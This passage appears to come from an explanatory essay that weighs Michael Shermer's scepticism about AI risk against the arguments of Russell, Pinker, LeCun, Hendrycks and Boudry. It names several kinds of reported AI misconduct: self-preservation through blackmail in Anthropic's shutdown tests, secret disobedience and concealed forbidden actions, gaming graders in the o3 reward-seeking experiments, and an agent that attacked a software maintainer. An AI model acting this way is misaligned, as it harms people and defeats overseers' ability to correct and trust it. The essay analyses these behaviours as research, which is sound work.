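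The missile example is a good answer to the claim that pursuing something requires feeling. It doesn't fully answer Chorost, who also said that when people resisted, an AI would have to think of countermeasures and want to carry them out. A missile can follow a moving target, but it can't think of countermeasures. Programs that play the board game Go are a better counterexample, since they find replies to an opponent's plans without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. In the 2020 debate, Russell imagined a general in the position of a human Go player, facing an AI that had anticipated everything he tried.

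### The chain of ifs

Graves also answered the argument, which Shermer takes from Winfield, that AI risk depends on a chain of ifs. He accepts the logic, and adds that extra detail can make a story feel more probable while making it less probable. But he says he is predicting outcomes that could come about in several ways. People might build a general AI through better algorithms, faster hardware or closer study of the brain, and if one approach fails, another may work. If three independent approaches each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. Likewise, many different mistaken goals could set an AI against its operators.

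This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because people still have to build the AI, give it a wrong goal and then fail to stop it. If the chance of building it is 87.5 percent and each later step has a 50 percent chance given the one before, the total is about 22 percent. That is much higher than the 3 percent for Winfield's five steps at even odds, but far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expresses.

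Pinker broadened the objection in 2023 in emails to the writer Richard Hanania. Hanania, who had published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence, suggested that arguments about IQ had led people to picture intelligence as a single scale for animals, humans and machines. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval a paragraph in which Pinker complains that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption after another and ignore the "messy and unanticipatable nuisances" of the real world. He calls this an occupational hazard of communities that pride themselves on brainpower.

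The complaint is a fair criticism of scenarios like Barrat's, in which a superintelligence hides copies of itself online and tricks people into letting it build nanotechnology. It is less fair to Graves, who tried not to rely on such scenarios.

### The iPhone and the bee

In the 2020 debate, Pinker addressed the survival argument directly, which Shermer's essays do not. He described it as the claim that any intelligent system must maximize its own survival "at all costs", because it cannot achieve its goal if it does not exist. He called this fallacious. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that nobody would buy a phone that whined and disobeyed as its power ran low. His other example was the honeybee, which dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony and not itself.

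The examples defeat the claim as Pinker states it, but Bostrom and Omohundro make a weaker claim. An iPhone does not plan, so it cannot work out that a dead battery would interfere with anything. The bee fits Bostrom's account quite well, because an agent that values survival only as a means to an end should give it up whenever dying serves that end better. Pinker's remark about the whining phone is a better argument, since customers do reject products that misbehave, but it applies only to misbehaviour they can see.

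### One goal or many

Pinker thought most of the frightening stories were about collateral damage, in which an AI pursues one goal and ignores everything else. He repeated his view that such stories refute themselves, because engineers never build for only one goal. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He had made the point more sharply the year before, after Torres attacked his book *Enlightenment Now* in Salon. In an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker wrote that a single-goal AI "is certainly A, but it is not in the least bit I", and noted that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard.

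That last claim is hard to reconcile with Hume. If goals are independent of intelligence, a machine can pursue one narrow goal and still be extremely intelligent. Russell pointed out that Pinker was now using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people would wish, and suggested talking about a "superoptimizer" instead. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but he thought nobody would be foolish enough to give one power.

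Russell called the contrast between one goal and many a red herring, because a machine's goals, however many it has, together amount to a ranking of possible futures. He saw the danger in what that ranking leaves out. People listing human values wouldn't think to include the colour of the sky, yet they would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Russell added that an optimizer will typically push things missing from its objective to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly with the things included.

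Suppose a machine divides 100 hectares between wheat and woodland, but its objective counts only wheat. It will plant wheat on all 100 hectares, even if its owners would happily have given up ten of them for trees. Adding woodland to the objective fixes that mistake but not any other omissions. Russell invited Pinker to write down the correct objective in his next paper, so that others could look for ways it would fail.

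Pinker replied that the actual scare stories all involve a single goal, such as curing cancer or making everyone happy, and that AI researchers hardly need a warning against those. He is right about the stories, but Russell's reply about omissions is stronger because it applies to sensible designers who do their best.

### Would testing be enough?

Pinker's answer to the problem of omissions was that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before they let it control anything. Russell doubted that this would be enough. Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic circuits. Formal verification, a method of proving that a design meets its specification, would have caught the fault. Testing a powerful AI would be much harder, because the testers would have to foresee how the machine and the rest of the world would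 affect each other.

Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to foresee every human countermeasure. A superintelligence, he argued, would have to learn by experiment, no faster than the physical world allows, and would make mistakes. Russell accepted part of this and dismissed as nonsense the idea that a machine could predict a person's life a century ahead. But he argued that an optimizer doesn't need perfect foresight to do great damage. His example was the fossil fuel industry, which he said had pursued profit and outwitted the rest of humanity over climate change. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm.

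Pinker's argument is good against the idea of a machine that never fails, but it is less reassuring about one that sometimes fails and tries again, particularly as AI has improved so much since 2020. That year, Russell expected about another decade of progress from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and thought the field would hit a wall only if it failed to bring back the other ideas of AI. Pinker said that in some ways it had "already hit the wall". One of his examples was a digital assistant that listed the nearest McDonald's when asked for fast food other than McDonald's.

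### How likely did Russell think it was?

Russell predicted less than some of his allies' critics expected. He told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or find a way to make the machines provably safe. Shermer similarly expects warning signs and time to act on them.

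Pinker and Russell disagree about what produces the safeguards. In his 2019 email, Pinker had accused Russell of a "two-step" in which he imagined a technology without obvious safeguards and then announced that it needed them. Russell replied in the debate that safety engineering consists largely of doing this. For example, designers change a reactor's pipes only after somebody asks what happens if its molten sodium meets the water in its turbines.

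Pinker answered that worry can itself do harm. He thinks exaggerated fear of nuclear power has slowed the response to climate change. He also objects to multiplying a tiny probability by the vast number of people who might one day live, because that reasoning would justify spending money to prevent the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell said that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

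The gerbil argument works against people who grant that the risk is minute but demand action anyway. Russell was not arguing that a minute risk demands action, and he later became more insistent about precautions. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

### LeCun's version

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made Shermer's case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* in September 2019. It appeared in Scientific American, which had also published Shermer's 2017 column. They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. They wrote that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They also pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent and largely solitary, and whose females do not seek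 dominance.

Russell challenged them on Facebook, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). In his harsher version of the coffee robot example, a human might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human first. If the robot's only reward comes from coffee, its best plan includes pressing the button.

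Without disputing the calculation, LeCun replied that the robot would have no further reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, and that people could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. If all that failed, he said, they could attack the machine physically or build a second AI to neutralize it. Zador added that killing people is risky for a robot unless it is all-powerful, in which case it could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

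LeCun's point about the delivered coffee is correct for a task that ends, but running a company or a power grid is ongoing. His other replies no longer depend on evolution. He first argued that machines would have no reason to protect themselves, but later argued that people would notice a bad objective and correct it. People can correct it only if the machine lets them, which is the problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied.

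LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since capable engineers had evidently put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because the company saw the side effects and changed the objective. The example supports both of them, since competent people do deploy bad objectives on a huge scale and can repair the damage when the system doesn't resist.

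Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to summarize the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not, given the stakes. He worried that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react. Alex Turner, whose theorem concerns how many goals favour seeking power, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that an AI learns to seek it.

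### How far Shermer engaged

Shermer's magazine printed his essay and Graves's reply side by side, and he interviewed Russell for his podcast in February 2020. According to the notes for Skeptic's *Michael Shermer with Stuart Russell*, they discussed the problem of aligning AI values, Hume on facts and values, and Russell's response to Pinker and Kevin Kelly. Shermer released the episode on 2 June, about two weeks before Russell's debate with Pinker appeared. He later talked to the science-fiction author David Brin about alignment and Yudkowsky's Time article. He interviewed Bostrom in 2024, and the topics listed for Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?* were mostly about what happens if AI goes well, including life after scarcity, mind uploading and colonizing the galaxy.

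Shermer's 2024 essay for Skeptic shows little influence from these conversations. He names neither Torres nor Graves, and he repeats Pinker's point about alpha males and Winfield's about the chain of ifs. As in the 2017 essay, he describes Russell as a Cambridge University computer scientist, although the notes to Shermer's own interview place Russell at Berkeley. His main example of gradual progress is the car, although Torres had objected in 2017 that cars are a poor guide to the pace of AI because they cannot design better cars. He also quotes Chorost again on the impossibility of wanting without feeling, and does not mention the missile.

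## Whether trained AI systems acquire such drives

Shermer's argument assumes that nothing like natural selection acts on machines. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces already selects among AI systems in this way. He was also the lead author of the overview that Shermer recommends.

### Natural selection or domestication

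Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI seems to meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. Web browsers went through something similar. Google's Chrome spread, Internet Explorer fell out of use, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

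Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends or feels. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. An AI that persuades its owners never to deactivate it will also last longer than one that doesn't. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less scrupulous AIs would outcompete its own.

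In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and most breeds are docile because breeders chose which animals would reproduce. Biologists usually define domestication by this control over reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since some breeders want aggressive dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

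The dispute is largely about how often people would catch a misbehaving AI, and whether they would then stop using it. Suppose half of all AIs have the "don't get caught" instruction, and companies make 10 percent more copies of these than of the law-abiding ones in each generation. After 25 generations, they make up about 92 percent of the total. If people also detect and withdraw a fifth of them in every generation, their share falls to about 4 percent. Their share stays at half if people detect and withdraw about 9 percent of them per generation.

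In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) is optimistic about both. He points out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and the public insisted on it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed its poor security. But plane crashes are obvious, and Hendrycks notes that a product can spread by merely appearing useful. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder can act "only on external and visible characters".

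That limit would matter more for an AI that understood how people were selecting it and hid its faults. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the argument risks being circular. Natural selection could produce that selfishness only if it grew over many generations without developers responding effectively. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't cover an AI whose motive for deception came from something other than natural selection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and they leave instrumental convergence out of their paper.

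Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AIs dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. Boudry says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously than he did. Friederich, who is more worried than Boudry about AI in general, has become less worried about these scenarios.

### Training as a kind of evolution

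The journalist Robert Wright, who has written several books on evolution, sees the resemblance in the training of a single system. According to the notes for *Are We Building a God?*, a 2026 episode of Shermer's *Skeptic* podcast, Wright argued that neural networks discover solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into human brains. In an example from Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), an episode of the AI and law podcast *Scaling Laws*, networks that learn to recognize images develop edge detectors much like those in the human visual system, although nobody tells them to.

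If training can produce abilities that nobody designed, it might also produce motives that nobody designed. Shermer could reasonably reply that natural selection produced a fear of death because it rewarded survival and reproduction, whereas training rewards a network for predicting the next word or passing a test. Detecting edges helps a network recognize images, but wanting to live doesn't obviously help it with anything that developers score.

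Shermer asked Wright why a superintelligence would seek power. One possible reason is that customers would pay for an AI that does. The topic list for *The God We Deserve*, another interview with Wright, on The Cognitive Revolution, includes why there is market demand for "selectively-honest, power-sensing agents". A house buyer who negotiates through an AI, for instance, would not want it to tell the seller the most they can afford. This complicates the comparison with dogs, because an owner who wants an obedient AI may also want it to be cunning with everyone else.

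### HAL and the chess program

Boudry addressed instrumental convergence in an essay for Human Progress about HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills crew members who plan to disconnect it. The essay is the strongest recent version of Shermer's position because Boudry responds to this argument, which Shermer does not answer in his own essays.

Boudry thinks the convergence argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". An animal's goals all trace back to the reproduction of its genes, so staying alive matters to it in almost every situation. A chess program also has a goal in a loose sense, since it picks the moves most likely to win. But no chess program resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate, because its goal covers only the game it is playing. Boudry wants designers to keep AI goals conditional and limited in time, so that an AI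 pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. He suggests adding a clause that sets the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

The chess program shows that a machine can plan extremely well without protecting itself. But its only options are moves on a board, and it has no representation of itself as a program or of the possibility of being unplugged. It resembles Pinker's iPhone in this respect, and is little evidence of how an agent would act after reading in its owner's email that the owner plans to replace it.

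The zero-reward clause is more useful, because it would make the coffee robot leave its off switch alone. The designer still has to define resistance, including whether it covers talking the owner out of a shutdown. The condition "only while you are running" also needs care, because an AI that earns a point for every hour of work has a reason to keep running, even though it earns nothing after it stops.

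A more serious difficulty is that developers train a language model by rewarding its outputs, rather than by writing goals into it as they might write rules into a chess program. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well, but different motives may lead to the same scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions two well-known cases. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. An image classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

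These cases contradict the simpler claim that a machine has only the motives its designers intended. They are consistent with what Shermer says about evolved drives, since neither system wanted to survive or dominate anyone. Boudry may have described the right goal for an AI, but developers also need a way to tell whether training has produced it.

### Blackmail and the role-play reading

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of tests called "Agentic Misalignment". In the best-known test, a model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the highest rate of blackmail at 96 percent, for Claude Opus 4.

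Boudry is unimpressed, pointing out that the prompt was full of hints towards blackmail and that sympathetic colleagues in the story wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were facing execution. He and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind read the model's apparent self-preservation as role-play that continues a story suggested by the prompt, not as the expression of a goal of its own. Krier says that a model in a romance novel would produce romance in the same way.

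Anthropic's research on the cause partly supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs, and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

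Two experiments support this view. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well. The model misbehaved less often afterwards, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

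This explanation creates a problem for Shermer that neither Hendrycks nor Bostrom raised. A language model didn't evolve, but the people who wrote its training text did, and their writing is full of fear of death, ambition and revenge. A model that learns to continue human writing can learn to act out those motives without being selected for survival or calculating that survival would serve a goal. But the text is also full of kindness and fair dealing, and the experiment with stories gives some support to Shermer's suggestion that machines could acquire the better human motives too.

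Whether the blackmail was role-play matters for predicting what a model will do next, because a model playing a part should behave differently in a different story, whereas a model with its own goal should pursue it in many. The distinction matters much less to the person who receives the threat. Boudry accepts this and thinks the ability to take on such a role is reason enough to deny today's agents free access to people's email and bank accounts.

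The same behaviour can also appear outside staged tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software project after he rejected its contribution, in order to make him change his mind. The role-play reading offers little reassurance about harm if it can explain real misconduct as easily as misconduct in a test. Its defenders could say that this agent was playing an aggrieved programmer, but that would only explain where the behaviour came from.

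Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail on the original test. In Haiku 4.5's case this is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved considerably more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The later models' results are stronger evidence because Anthropic did not train any other released model on those scenarios, although newer models' training data may include descriptions of the published test.

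Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, using 14 newer models from six developers. In some runs, models secretly disobeyed the people they were working for. The researchers ran each scenario only 20 times per model, enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. The motives the researchers describe include protecting another model and influencing an evaluation, so self-preservation is not the only unintended motive worth looking for.

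### Can designers choose the motives?

Kutasov and colleagues also compared different kinds of training. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of this kind brought it to about 1 percent. A different set, in which the AI advises people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

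These results partly support Shermer and Pinker, because engineers found a fault and largely repaired it. But nobody at Anthropic had put the tendency to blackmail into Claude, and the obvious repair barely worked. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to conceal forbidden actions.

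Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a motive that comes from how models are scored in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

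To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

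| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on. Its preferences among users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, which had no role in scoring, changed comparatively little.

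OpenAI presumably did not want a model that ranks the grader above OpenAI. Natural selection did not produce this motive, and imitation of human writing doesn't explain why it grew during training. It resembles the motive in Graves's reward-button example, in which a machine pleases its trainer only until it can seize the button. Højmark and colleagues mention that possibility as an extreme case but did not observe it in this experiment. Caring about a grader is also very different from wanting to survive.

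The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The versions of o3 also lacked the safety training that a released product would get.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) examines why training would favour such a motive in some cases and not others. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, had suggested that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and the new framework predicts the same when the amount of computing stays fixed.

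Suppose developers train a model on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced only there, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all 100, so training strengthens the habit more often than any single trick. This is a form of selection, although it acts on tendencies within one model rather than on a population of competing machines. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but they may not foresee which tendency will score best.
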